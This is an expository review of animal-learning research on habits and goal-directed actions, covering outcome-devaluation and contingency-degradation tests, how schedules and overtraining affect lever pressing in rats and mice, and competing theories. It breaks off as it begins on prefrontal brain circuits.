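# Habitual and goal-directed control in animal learning, and the successor representation

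## Habits, goal-directed actions and the test that separates them

Instrumental learning is learning through the consequences of one's own actions. For example, a rat that receives a food pellet when it presses a lever will press more and more over the following days. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since the 1890s, in cats, rats, mice, pigeons and people, and much of their debate has been about what the animal learns. The rat may press because it expects the lever to produce food and wants food now, which psychologists call a goal-directed action. Or the press may be a habit, triggered by the sight of the box and the lever because food followed presses there in the past, regardless of how much the rat values the food now.

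Habitual and goal-directed actions look the same as long as the animal wants the food they earn. They differ when the animal stops wanting it, so the standard laboratory test makes the food undesirable and measures whether the animal keeps working for it.

### Two accounts of one lever press

Edward Thorndike gave the habit account its first general form. He shut cats in puzzle boxes, with food in view outside, and timed how long each cat took to get out. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) describes how a cat began by clawing, biting and squeezing at everything. Over repeated trials, the useless movements dropped away and the one that worked, such as pulling a string, came sooner. Thorndike saw no sign that the cat understood why it worked. His law of effect holds that a satisfying consequence strengthens the link between a situation and a response, called a stimulus-response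 (S-R) association, without the animal keeping any record of the consequence.

Some behaviour looks habitual. In 1908 Carr and Watson trained rats until they knew a maze well, then shortened one of its alleys, and the rats ran into the end wall.

Edward Tolman thought the S-R account was too simple to explain most of what rats do in mazes. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe the dispute as being over whether the brain works like a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing movements, or like a map. Tolman's best-known evidence for the map is latent learning, which happens without reward and shows only later. Tolman and Honzik (1930) ran three groups of rats through a maze with many dead ends. One group found food at the end on every trial, and another never did. The third group found nothing for ten trials and food from the eleventh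 on. By the twelfth trial, these rats were making as few wrong turns as the rats that had found food from the start, so they must have learned a good deal about the layout during the unrewarded trials.

This result doesn't settle what an animal learns when it presses a lever. Blaisdell points out that the food on the eleventh trial was a new event in the goal box and might have directly reinforced new S-R associations. Dolan and Dayan add that navigation may depend on special mechanisms for geometry. A cleaner experiment would use a simple, non-spatial response and change the outcome's value without letting the animal experience the changed outcome as a result of responding. If the response changed anyway, the animal would have to hold a response-outcome (R-O) association, a learned link between the response and the particular outcome it produces.

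### Outcome devaluation, step by step

Experimenters first train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, such as sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, they give it the same food and inject it with lithium chloride, a salt that makes it feel sick. After a few such pairings, the rat will hardly touch the food. Finally, they put it back in the box with the lever and count its presses. Presses earn nothing at this stage, so psychologists call it an extinction test.

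A rat with only an S-R association should press as before, because the sickness came after eating and in a different place, and so did not change the link between the box and the press. A rat with an R-O association can combine its knowledge that this lever gives those pellets with its knowledge that the pellets are now disgusting, so it should press less from the start of the test.

Giving the pellets away from the lever keeps the rat from connecting the lever or the box with being ill. Experimenters withhold reward in the test because the pellets, now aversive, would soon reduce pressing even in a rat that pressed purely from habit. An unpleasant consequence weakens an S-R association just as a pleasant one strengthens it. Nelson (2006) points out in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* that a drop in pressing during a rewarded test can come from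 either knowledge of the outcome or punishment of a habit, and that the amount of pressing alone doesn't show which.

Every rat tested without reward eventually stops pressing, so its own earlier rate of pressing is a poor baseline and the experimenter needs a control group. In the usual design, which Bouton (2021) describes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, the control rats receive the same pellets and the same lithium but on separate days. They become just as ill, but the illness isn't paired with the food, so a difference in pressing between the groups can't be a general after-effect of sickness.

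Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used a stricter control. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind regardless of whether they pressed. The experimenters then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and the control group an aversion to the other food. Both groups now had an aversion to a familiar food, but only the experimental group had earned that food by pressing the lever. In the extinction test, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

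Adams and Dickinson ran the experiment twice. They gave the two foods on separate days the first time, and alternated them strictly within each session the second time so that the box was associated about equally with both. The result was the same. They also checked afterwards, in a test where presses earned food again, that the control rats disliked the free food about as strongly as the others disliked theirs. A weaker aversion in the control group could otherwise have explained the whole difference.

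The training was short. By Nelson's account, the rats earned 50 rewards at one per press and another 50 at an average of one per nine presses. That matters because a similar experiment by Adams, published a year earlier, had produced the opposite result. Those rats trained for five days, mostly on a schedule that limited rewards by time. An aversion to the pellets made no difference to their pressing in extinction, though they did press less once the pellets came back. Nelson takes this pattern as a sign that the amount or type of training had already produced a habit. Blaisdell's explanation for the early failures is that the rats had no chance to taste the food again after the illness and find out that they now disliked it. Either explanation seems to fit these results.

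Colwill and Rescorla (1985) instead used each rat as its own control. Their rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain. One response earned a sugar solution and the other earned food pellets, with the combinations varied across rats. The experimenters then paired one outcome with a mild toxin and tested the rats without reward. Blaisdell reports that the rats cut back on the response that had earned the outcome paired with the toxin and kept up the other, whether that outcome was sugar or pellets.

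This result is harder to explain away than a difference between groups. A rat that felt ill should do less of everything. So should a rat that disliked the box or had merely learned that bad food turns up there, since it made both responses in the same box. To drop one response and keep the other, the rat has to know which response produced which food.

### Poison or a full stomach

Experimenters commonly devalue a food either with lithium or by letting the animal eat as much of it as it likes just before the test. In a study that Blaisdell describes, Balleine and Dickinson (1998) trained rats to press one lever for a salty carbohydrate solution and another for a lemon-flavoured one. They then gave the rats an hour of free access to one flavour and tested both levers without reward. The rats pressed less on the lever that had produced that flavour. Their lower overall hunger does not explain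 the difference, because it would have reduced pressing on both levers.

Satiety wears off, so the same animal can be tested in both conditions. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a typical current version of the test. Each mouse had 45 minutes with a liquid food before each of two tests. Before one test, the food was the flavour the mouse had earned by pressing, and before the other it was a flavour the mouse had only encountered elsewhere. The mice consumed similar amounts both times, so they were equally full, and those with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for.

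A taste aversion takes longer to set up and has its own complication, which is the basis of Blaisdell's reading of the early failures. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which rats that had been ill once after drinking sucrose kept pressing for it unless they had tasted it again in the meantime. The proposed explanation is that illness changes how the food will taste, but the rat learns this only when it next tastes the food. *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance* notes that giving rats an anti-nausea drug while they acquire the aversion weakens its later effect on responding, which fits this explanation.

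Rescorla, however, found that a single pairing with illness did reduce responding, even without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close the response was to the food. In their own earlier experiments, rats had to push a panel to reach the food after pressing the lever, but Rescorla's boxes had no panel. To test this idea, they trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sucrose. They made half the rats ill immediately afterwards and the other half ill six hours later, too late for the sucrose to lose its appeal. In extinction the next day, the rats made ill immediately performed the second action, the one closer to the sucrose, less than the other rats did, but the groups did not differ on the first action. In a further experiment, letting rats taste the sucrose again reduced the first action too.

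So a rat can know that the lever leads to sucrose and still press it because it hasn't yet learned that sucrose now disgusts it. The usual criterion would misclassify this pressing as habitual. Repeated pairings should largely prevent this error, since the rat encounters the sucrose again each time.

Satiety avoids that problem but introduces another, because the animal is trained hungry and tested full. In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues suggest that this change of state may act like a change of surroundings and restore goal-directed control by itself. They also note that devaluation with lithium detects habits more reliably than devaluation by satiety. Anyone comparing two conflicting experiments should probably check the devaluation method before drawing conclusions about the training.

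### Changing the link instead of the outcome

There is another way to ask whether a rat knows what its pressing does. The experimenter can leave the food as attractive as ever and make the pressing pointless. This is contingency degradation, and Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, sets it out in terms of two probabilities: the probability of the outcome given the response, P(O | R), and the probability of the outcome without it, P(O | no R). What the response contributes is the difference:

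P(O | R) − P(O | no R)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet with probability 0.05 in any second when it presses a lever, and never in a second when it doesn't. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.05, so pressing is worth the effort. The experimenter then starts delivering free pellets in seconds without a press. Once these also come with probability 0.05, the difference is zero and the rat would get just as much food without pressing. A rat that is sensitive to the causal link between pressing and food should stop pressing, even though its presses still produce food as often as before.

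Free food might suppress pressing simply because it fills the rat up and keeps it busy at the food cup. To control for this, Colwill and Rescorla (1986) again used two responses, each with its own outcome, and gave only one of the outcomes for free. In Blaisdell's summary, the rats slowed down on the response that earned the free outcome and carried on with the other. In other experiments, both responses slowed somewhat, but the one whose outcome had become free slowed more.

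If the experimenter raises P(O | no R) further, the difference turns negative and pressing reduces the amount of food the rat gets. The extreme case is the omission test, in which food arrives only if the animal refrains from pressing, and a press cancels or delays it. Researchers first used omission to separate instrumental responses from Pavlovian ones, which a signal for food elicits regardless of what the response achieves. Holland (1979) paired a tone with food but withheld the food whenever a rat approached the food cup during the tone. The rats still learned to approach. So an animal that keeps responding under omission needn't have a habit, because the signal may be eliciting the response.

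By the definition most researchers use, a goal-directed action depends on both the link between response and outcome and the outcome's current value. Contingency degradation tests for the first and outcome devaluation for the second, and the two tests sometimes agree. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, Vandaele and colleagues (2017) put the same rats through contingency degradation and then devaluation by taste aversion. Neither reduced lever pressing, although the rats now ate much less of the devalued food, including in the test box.

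But the tests need not agree. Devaluation leaves the causal structure unchanged and tests whether an old memory of the outcome, combined with its new value, guides the response. Degradation tests whether the animal notices that the statistics of its world have changed, which requires new learning and may be slow. A rat could remember exactly what the lever gives and still take days to learn that free pellets have made pressing it unnecessary. The omission test can also make a habitual animal look goal-directed. An animal with only S-R associations, and no knowledge of outcomes, would eventually press less under omission because its presses now go unrewarded.

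*Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* recommends that researchers limit their claims to the manipulation they performed, and not assume that behavior insensitive to devaluation is habitual in every respect. This seems right, and it applies to much of the literature, because Watson and colleagues observe that most habit research relies on devaluation alone.

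### What a missing effect leaves open

The devaluation test gives stronger evidence for goal-directed control than for habit. When a rat selectively stops making the response whose outcome has lost its value, it shows that it knows what the response produces. If it keeps pressing, the conclusion that it is acting out of habit rests on the absence of an effect, which could be absent for many reasons.

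A rat may keep pressing simply because the devaluation didn't work. If it still wants the pellets and presses to get them, it will look exactly like a rat with a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) traced much apparently habitual behaviour in people to weak devaluation. Animal experiments can guard against this problem fairly well. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which rats treated with lithium ate far fewer sucrose pellets than rats treated with ordinary salt, yet the two groups pressed equally in extinction. Once presses earned pellets again, the lithium group pressed less. The lithium rats had therefore acquired an aversion, but it didn't affect their pressing until the pellets returned. This result still doesn't rule out the re-tasting explanation, at least when an animal has had little contact with the food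 since its illness, because a rewarded test also lets the animal taste the food.

Watson and colleagues list other reasons why an animal may keep responding for a devalued reward without having formed a habit. It may be confused, may never have learned which response earns which reward, or may be trying things out because it has noticed that the usual reward has stopped. A real effect of devaluation is also easy to miss in small groups of animals. The length of the test matters too, because the difference between devalued and control animals tends to be largest early on and shrinks as both groups stop pressing. Averaging over a long session may therefore hide a difference that was present in the first few minutes.

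Some critics doubt whether S-R associations are needed at all. Watson and colleagues discuss De Houwer's example of regular cinema-goers who eat stale popcorn. This looks like a habit triggered by the cinema, but these people may eat the popcorn because they feel a film isn't complete without it. On this view, the researcher has devalued one goal while the person pursues another. This objection is hard to answer in general because someone can always propose another hidden goal. Watson and colleagues reply with the example of a driver who sets out to visit a friend on a Saturday and ends up on the road to work, which serves none of the driver's goals that day.

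Beyond anecdote, there is a little positive evidence for an S-R association. Colwill (1994) taught rats one response in the presence of a light and another in the presence of a tone, both for the same outcome. She then taught them two new responses without signals, each for its own new outcome. Finally, she let the two original responses earn those new outcomes as well, again without signals. In the test, the light selectively changed one of the new responses and the tone selectively changed the other. The light had never accompanied the new response it changed, or that response's outcome. It could affect the new response only through the response originally made in the light, so the rat must have linked the light to that original response. Watson and colleagues consider the design elegant but rare.

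A single failure to find a devaluation effect is weak evidence for a habit. The evidence is stronger when the same procedure, in the same laboratory, produces an effect in animals with different training, and when a later test confirms that the animals acquired the aversion.

### Schedules, and some words for what an agent stores

Most training rewards only some presses, because animals that have always earned food for each press soon stop pressing when the food stops, which leaves little to measure in extinction. A ratio schedule gives a reward after some number of presses. If the number averages ten, a rat that presses 20 times a minute earns two pellets a minute, and a rat that presses 40 times earns four. An interval schedule rewards the first press after some time has passed. If the time averages 30 seconds, the rat can earn at most about two pellets a minute, and pressing 40 times a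 minute instead of 20 earns it almost nothing extra.

Habits seem to appear sooner on interval schedules than on ratio schedules. Dickinson's influential explanation is that an animal stays goal-directed as long as it experiences a correlation between how fast it responds and how much reward it gets, and it experiences little of that correlation on an interval schedule. Bouton remarks that surprisingly few experiments have tested whether the lack of an experienced correlation also explains why habits emerge with long practice.

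Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn from reward, has more exact terms for what a learner might store. A policy specifies what to do in each situation, such as pressing the lever when in a particular box. A value is an estimate of the long-run reward that will follow from being in a situation or taking an action in it. A model of the world is knowledge of what leads to what, such as that this lever produces sucrose or that the left-hand alley is a dead end. An agent with a model can work out values when it needs them and use them to choose its actions.

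In these terms, an animal can fail the devaluation test for more than one reason. It may have stored only a response, as Thorndike supposed, or it may have stored a running estimate of the value of pressing without storing which food that value came from. In either case, it will not adjust until it presses and receives the devalued food, whereas an animal with a model can adjust beforehand.

Dolan and Dayan think habitual and goal-directed control are probably points along a spectrum. At one end, the agent produces stored responses. At the other, it plans by working out what each action would lead to and what that outcome is currently worth. In between, an agent might store part of the work and compute the rest. It is unclear which way training moves an agent along this spectrum, and whether the direction is the same for animals and artificial agents. Everyday experience suggests that training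 moves an agent towards stored responses, and Tolman's group saw something similar in rats, which stopped to look back and forth at a choice point less often as they gained experience. Repetition makes a stored response more reliable, and using it saves the effort of working out the answer again. But further training also improves the agent's model of its world, which makes planning more rewarding, so one could argue for movement in either direction.

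## What extended training does to lever pressing in rats and mice

Psychologists have long assumed that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. To test this, experimenters train some animals briefly and others for much longer, then devalue the food and compare how much each group presses in extinction. In the first experiments, longer training made pressing less sensitive to devaluation, as expected, but later results have been much less consistent. In some experiments, long training made no difference, and in others the animals were sensitive to devaluation only after weeks of practice.

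### The founding experiments

Adams (1982) let rats earn a reward with every press of a lever. By Nelson's account, one group stopped after 100 rewards and another after 500. Half of each group then received the food for free in the box, followed by lithium. The other half spent the same time in the box without food and received a harmless saline injection. In the extinction test, rats with the food aversion pressed significantly less than their controls if they had earned 100 rewards, but about as much if they had earned 500. Once presses earned food again, the aversion reduced pressing after both amounts of training, so the long-trained rats had acquired it too.

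The control rats never became ill, so illness itself might have slightly reduced pressing in the other rats. The effect of illness can't explain the main result, because the rats trained with 500 rewards had the same injections as those trained with 100 and kept pressing.

The rats in the 500 group had pressed more and had also eaten more of the food. Adams ran two further experiments to find out which of these mattered. In one, rats worked on the same schedules as in Adams and Dickinson's experiment, pressing about 500 times for only 100 rewards. Rats that did this in two days still pressed less after devaluation, so 500 presses alone don't produce a habit. But rats that did the same work over ten days showed no effect of devaluation.

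In the other experiment, devaluation again affected rats that had earned 100 rewards but not rats that had earned 500. Adams gave another group nine sessions of free food with the levers withdrawn before its last 500 presses, which earned about one reward per ten presses. These rats had earned no more food than the sensitive group, but devaluation didn't affect them either. Eating the food in the box seems to have contributed to this insensitivity even when the rats did nothing to earn it.

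Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) varied the schedule instead of the amount of training. After initial training in which every press was rewarded, their rats had just two sessions on a ratio or interval schedule, with 30 rewards per session. These schedules usually differ in the probability that a press is rewarded and in the time between rewards, and either difference could affect learning. The researchers therefore added a ratio group matched to the interval rats on reward probability, and an interval group matched to the ratio rats on time between rewards. Only the two ratio groups pressed less after devaluation.

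*The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice* reports the same difference after longer training. Over 14 days, the experimenters raised the requirement for one group of mice to an average of 20 presses per reward, and the waiting time for another group, on an interval schedule, to an average of 60 seconds. Only the interval group became insensitive to devaluation.

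*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) replicated the overtraining effect in 27 mice whose heads were held still so that later studies can record from their brain cells during training. The mice first earned a drop of liquid food with every press, until they had pressed 50 times in an hour on two consecutive days. They then spent one day on an interval schedule averaging 15 seconds, followed by either two or seven days at 30 seconds. Devaluation sharply reduced pressing in the mice with two days at 30 seconds (p < 0.0001, where p is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if devaluation had no effect), but had no reliable effect in those with seven (p = 0.63).

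An omission test supported the same conclusion. Food arrived every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the wait. The mice trained for seven days pressed more than those trained for two, and so got less food. They still pressed more the next day in a short test without food.

The design isolates the effect of longer training, because both groups worked on the same schedule and differed only in the five extra days. The 1983 result looks odd by comparison, because two sessions on an interval schedule were enough to make Dickinson's rats insensitive, while two days at 30 seconds left these mice goal-directed. The species and procedures differ, so the comparison can't show why, but it suggests that the amount of training needed to produce a habit on an interval schedule isn't fixed.

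### Sensitivity that appears late

Most experiments on overtraining test animals at only two points, which can't reveal a rise followed by a fall. Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017) tested rats at four points in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*. Their 32 rats pressed for pellets for half an hour a day on an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds. The researchers tested separate groups after 2, 8 or 16 sessions, then tested the 16-session group again after 31. Before testing, each rat ate as much as it liked of either the pellets or ordinary chow.

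Devaluation had no detectable effect on lever pressing after two sessions (p = 0.99) or eight (p = 0.38), although on the standard account its effect should have been largest after two. It clearly reduced pressing after 16 sessions (p < 0.0005), but the effect was no longer reliable after 31 (p = 0.18).

The earliest and latest results in this sequence are weaker evidence than those in the middle. The test after 31 sessions involved only ten rats, so its p-value of 0.18 is compatible with an effect that had shrunk without disappearing. In the early tests, all three groups pressed about equally little when they were full of pellets, but the groups with more training pressed more when they were full of chow. The less-trained rats therefore had less room to show a reduction.

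Iguchi and colleagues also found evidence in a choice test that the early rats differed from the late ones. Each rat could press its usual lever or one that it had never pressed for food. After two training sessions, the rats showed no reliable preference. After eight they favoured the usual lever, and after 31 they pressed it almost exclusively, in tight bursts. The researchers proposed that rats begin by exploring, then become goal-directed, and finally form habits. If so, experimenters who run a devaluation test early in training can mistake an animal that hasn't yet learned what its lever does for one that has formed a habit. This might apply to the rats trained on an interval schedule in the 1983 study, which had earned only 60 rewards on that schedule. However, Iguchi and colleagues acknowledge that other laboratories have found sensitivity to devaluation after fewer sessions than this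 study used, and suggest that their albino strain may learn slowly.

Garr and colleagues (2020) also found that goal-directed control emerged late in training, as summarised in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues, 2025). After moderate training, rats on an interval schedule averaging 15 seconds were sensitive to devaluation, but rats on one averaging 45 seconds were not. With more training, the rats on the 45-second schedule became sensitive too.

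Some of the most persistent exceptions come from ratio schedules. Garr and colleagues (2021) overtrained rats on ratio schedules and found that their behavior remained goal-directed and seemed to become more so. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, ten rats earned sugar solution with every fifth press of a lever that was always in the box. The experimenters tested these rats after 5, 22 and 43 sessions. Devaluation reduced their pressing each time, and the size of the effect didn't reliably change. These findings are hard to reconcile with Adams's, because Adams's long-trained rats also worked on ratio schedules.

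### Two levers instead of one

Nelson points out that many of the exceptions come from experiments in which animals learned more than one response. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) trained rats to poke their noses into a hole for one reward and to make two other responses for a different reward. They trained one of these two responses for a moderate time and the other for much longer, but devaluation reduced both equally. In their later experiment (1988), overtraining seemed to make rats more sensitive to devaluation.

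Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) tested whether the extra response was responsible. Their rats had two levers at the same time, each producing a different food on an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds. These rats remained goal-directed after extensive training. A comparison group had only one lever, which produced one of the foods, and received the other food for free. This group formed a habit even though it had also tasted both foods. Having to divide time between two ways of earning food apparently keeps an action goal-directed, since variety of food alone doesn't.

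One possible reason is that habits compete. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes a simulation of 500 agents with two levers and two foods. Each lever took presses away from the other, so neither habit became more than moderately strong even with extensive training, and the agents switched away from the devalued food. The simulation shows that competition could produce this result, but not that it does so in rats.

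A second lever doesn't always prevent habits. Dickinson, Squire and colleagues (1998) trained rats on two levers that both earned pellets, then arranged for presses on one lever to delay a sugar solution that otherwise arrived for free. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned to press that lever less, but rats that had earned 360 on each did not. The rats in *Stimulus control of habits*, which kept pressing despite their aversion to the pellets, also had two levers at once, and a signal indicated which one would earn pellets. The mice that formed habits over 14 days of interval training had one lever for grain pellets and another for chocolate pellets.

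### Rich and lean schedules

Hu and colleagues tested whether a second lever has its protective effect only if animals are free to choose between the levers. In three experiments with 24 male rats each, only one lever was in the box at a time. The levers alternated over 15 sessions, with a minute of darkness between them. They also tested whether the rate of reward matters, as Garr and colleagues had found with a single lever.

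In the first experiment, one lever earned pellets and the other earned vanilla-flavoured sugar solution. Each lever was available for five minutes at a time. The rich group's interval schedules averaged 15 seconds, while the experimenters lengthened the lean group's to 90 seconds over the first few days. They then gave each rat an aversion to one of its two rewards. In extinction, when presses earned nothing, the lean group pressed less on the lever for the devalued reward (p < 0.01), while the rich group pressed both levers about equally (p = 0.64). Both groups avoided the devalued reward once the levers delivered rewards again.

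This looks like the reverse of the result from Garr and colleagues (2020), where the richer schedule kept rats sensitive. The evidence is also weaker than the two p-values suggest, because a clear effect in one group and none in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. The direct test of that difference missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.09).

Because both groups had spent the same time at the levers, the rich rats had earned about 1,400 rewards and the lean rats about 470. In the second experiment, Hu and colleagues withdrew each lever after a set number of rewards instead of after five minutes, so that a rich group earned about 470 rewards and a lean group about 1,400. Devaluation reduced pressing (p = 0.004), with no reliable difference between the groups.

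| Average interval | About 470 rewards | About 1,400 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds (rich) | Pressed less for the devalued reward | No reliable difference |
| 90 seconds (lean) | Pressed less for the devalued reward | Pressed less for the devalued reward |

Neither a high rate of reward nor a large number of rewards was enough on its own to remove the effect of devaluation, which was absent only in the group that had both. That conclusion depends on comparing groups across two experiments, and the groups matched for number of rewards differed in how long they had with the lever. Rats rewarded at the low rate in the second experiment needed about 24 minutes with a lever to earn as many rewards as rats rewarded at the high rate in the first had earned in five.

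The third experiment trained each rat on both schedules. Each earned about 235 pellets on a rich lever and 700 of the same pellets on a lean one. Half of the rats then acquired an aversion to the pellets. These rats pressed both levers less than the other half did, and the difference was larger on the rich lever. Yet they still pressed the rich lever more than the lean one, relative to how much they had pressed each in training. Hu and colleagues think that a high rate of reward builds goal-directed control and habit at the same time. They interpret the large drop on the rich lever as strong goal-directed control, and the remaining pressing as habit, because the rats had by then stopped eating the pellets.

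The second half of that reading seems weakly supported. The rats without an aversion also pressed the rich lever more, so the rich lever may simply have produced more persistent pressing of every kind.

### Reward rates that stop varying

Dickinson's rate-correlation theory applies to overtraining as well as to the difference between schedules. It assumes that a rat judges the correlation between pressing and food from a short-term memory of how often each occurred in recent stretches of time.

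On a ratio schedule, reward always keeps pace with pressing. On an interval schedule, how much extra a faster rat earns depends on how fast it was pressing already. Food becomes available after T minutes on average, and a rat that makes B presses a minute at random moments takes another 1/B minutes on average to collect it. Its number of rewards per minute, R, is therefore

R = 1 / (T + 1/B)

If T is one minute, a rat that speeds up from one press a minute to two raises its rewards from 0.5 to 0.67 a minute. A rat that speeds up from 20 presses to 40 raises them only from 0.95 to 0.98. Even on an interval schedule, a slow beginner can therefore notice that pressing faster earns more rewards, but it will stop noticing this as it speeds up. Practice can also make the rate of pressing constant, on ratio schedules as well as interval ones. A well-trained rat that always presses 40 times a minute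 never finds out what happens when it presses 10 times, so it has no correlation between pressing and reward to notice.

*A theory of actions and habits* (Perez and Dickinson, 2020) combines this with a separate habit process that grows stronger when a reward closely follows a press. The summed strength of the two processes determines how much the animal presses.

The theory predicts the difference between ratio and interval schedules found in 1983, including in the groups with matched reward probability or matched spacing. It also explains why training with two levers might help keep pressing goal-directed, since switching between them gives the rat regular periods in which it neither presses one lever nor gets food from it. Nelson's own experiments support the theory too. Rats formed habits as their pressing became steady, and a change in the schedule or reward size made overtrained rats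 sensitive to devaluation again.

Other findings count against this explanation. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* cites experiments by DeRusso and colleagues, who trained mice on either varying or fixed intervals. Pressing faster earns equally little extra reward on both schedules, but only the mice on varying intervals became insensitive with extended training. Adams's rats that had nine sessions of free food also became insensitive, even though they had the same experience of pressing for food as the rats that stayed sensitive.

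Hu's rich group is even harder to explain. By the formula above, doubling the rate from 20 presses a minute to 40 earns about 9% more food when the interval averages 15 seconds, but less than 2% more when it averages 90, so the rich rats should, if anything, have noticed the correlation more easily. Hu and colleagues add that because their levers came one at a time with a minute between them, the theory has to assume a longer memory than usual to explain why the lean rats stayed goal-directed for so long.

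The long-lasting sensitivity on ratio schedules is weaker evidence than it seems against the theory that steady pressing produces habits. In the experiment that tested rats after 5, 22 and 43 sessions, the rate of pressing kept rising across training, so these rats may never have settled into steady pressing.

### How closely food follows a press

Garr and colleagues (2020) proposed that a response-outcome (R-O) association grows faster when food follows soon after a press. Every reward on these schedules comes right after a press, but the animal makes many other presses between rewards. On a rich schedule, food tends to follow soon after even these unrewarded presses, whereas on a lean schedule most presses come long before the next reward, so the animal would need more training to learn that pressing produces food.

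This explains why goal-directed control came late on the 45-second schedule and, in the experiment by Iguchi and colleagues, on the 60-second schedule. It is also consistent with the results from DeRusso's mice, because animals on a fixed interval learn to wait and press mostly near the end, shortly before the food arrives.

But closeness in time between press and food can't be the whole explanation. In a 1983 experiment, one interval group had its rewards spaced exactly like those of a ratio group, yet only the ratio group was sensitive to devaluation. More importantly, closeness in time doesn't explain why goal-directed control fades. The head-fixed mice lost their sensitivity to devaluation between the second and seventh days of training, even though food doesn't follow presses any less closely on the seventh day.

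Hu and colleagues try to fix this by proposing that both kinds of control grow with practice, and grow faster on rich schedules. An animal would begin insensitive to devaluation, become goal-directed once it had detected the link between pressing and food, and become insensitive again as habitual control caught up with goal-directed control. It would go through these stages more slowly on a lean schedule. This would explain why Garr's and Iguchi's rats were sensitive late in training, and why Hu's rats on the rich schedule were sensitive after 470 rewards but insensitive after 1,400.

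Almost any single result fits some point on such a curve. Testing the idea properly would require predicting when each stage will arrive on a given schedule and then checking at several points, as Iguchi and colleagues did on one schedule. Hu and colleagues call their own proposal speculative.

### Predictable rewards and falling attention

Thrailkill and colleagues (2018) proposed a third explanation after failing to produce a habit. Their rats could earn food only during a 30-second tone, on an interval schedule that also averaged 30 seconds. After 66 sessions and about 1,050 rewards, devaluing the food still reduced pressing. Rats that can earn food throughout a session may form habits after about 360 rewards.

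With these timings, about half of the tones ended before any food became available. The experimenters therefore compared rats that could earn food during every tone with rats that could earn it during only half of them, keeping the total number of rewards equal. The rats that could earn food during every tone formed a habit, and the others stayed goal-directed. The same research group replicated this result in 2021 with six-second tones.

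Thrailkill and colleagues base their explanation on Pearce and Hall's (1980) theory of attention, in which animals pay less attention to a signal once they can predict what follows it. They suggest that a rat likewise stops paying attention to its own actions once it knows food is coming, and the situation comes to trigger the response directly. Neither the rate correlation nor closeness in time clearly predicts the difference between these groups.

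The explanation fits the results less well when there is no tone. *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* notes that animals form habits on random interval schedules even though they can't predict when the next reward will become available. Conversely, rats stayed goal-directed for 43 sessions when food came after every fifth press, even though this made the food highly predictable.

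An older theory by Mackintosh (1975), that animals attend to whatever best predicts the reward and ignore poorer predictors, may fit these cases better. When every tone brings food, a rat can rely on the tone and ignore its own pressing. When the lever is always in the box and every fifth press brings food, pressing is the best predictor, so the rat should keep attending to it. The experimenters who ran that 43-session schedule found that rats became insensitive quickly when the lever instead entered the box at the start of each trial and left after the fifth press, so that its arrival worked as a signal. Mackintosh's theory might also explain the behavior of Adams's rats that received free food, since they had learned that the box itself produced food, but that experiment was not designed to test this.

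Attention doesn't easily explain every result either. In the 2021 work, rats formed habits when the lever's arrival was the signal, even if only half of the trials ended in reward. The researchers suspect that a lever sliding into the box is so noticeable that missed rewards do little to weaken its effect as a signal. They may be right, but they have no independent measure of how noticeable a signal must be for this to happen.

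### Which training produces habits

The evidence for habits is strongest when an animal has one lever and one food, works on a variable-interval schedule, and trains for many days until its pressing is steady. A signal that reliably announces food also favours habits, even on a ratio schedule or with two levers. Actions tend to stay goal-directed on ratio schedules without such a signal, when the animal divides its time between two levers that produce different foods, or when a signal for food is often wrong. These tendencies have known exceptions, such as the habits that Adams found on ratio schedules.

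The number of rewards alone doesn't reliably predict whether lever pressing has become habitual. Rats have failed the devaluation test after 60 rewards on an interval schedule and passed it after 1,400. More training can also make an animal more sensitive to devaluation, particularly when rewards are sparse and the animal needs time to learn what its presses do. Of the three explanations, the rate correlation accounts for the most results and attention best explains the effect of signals, but neither predicts how much training a given animal needs to form a habit.

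## The brain circuits involved, and what an overtrained animal still knows

When an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, it may have forgotten what the lever produces, or it may still know but no longer use that knowledge. An ordinary devaluation test can't distinguish these possibilities, because the rat presses in both cases. A better test is to change something else once the rat has formed the habit, without giving it a chance to relearn what the lever produces. Experimenters have done this by switching off parts of the brain and by giving rats unexpected food. If the rat then presses less for the devalued food, it must have known what the lever produces all along.

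### Two neighbouring regions of prefrontal cortex

The first studies of the brain circuits used permanent lesions. Killcross and Coutureau (2003) studied two regions of the prefrontal cortex, the part at the front of the brain that helps organise behaviour. They injected a toxin into the prelimbic cortex of eleven rats and into the infralimbic cortex, just below it, of eleven others. Ten more rats had surgery without the toxin. The researchers later excluded five rats whose damage had spread too far or affected only one side, leaving seven with infralimbic lesions and ten in each of the other groups.

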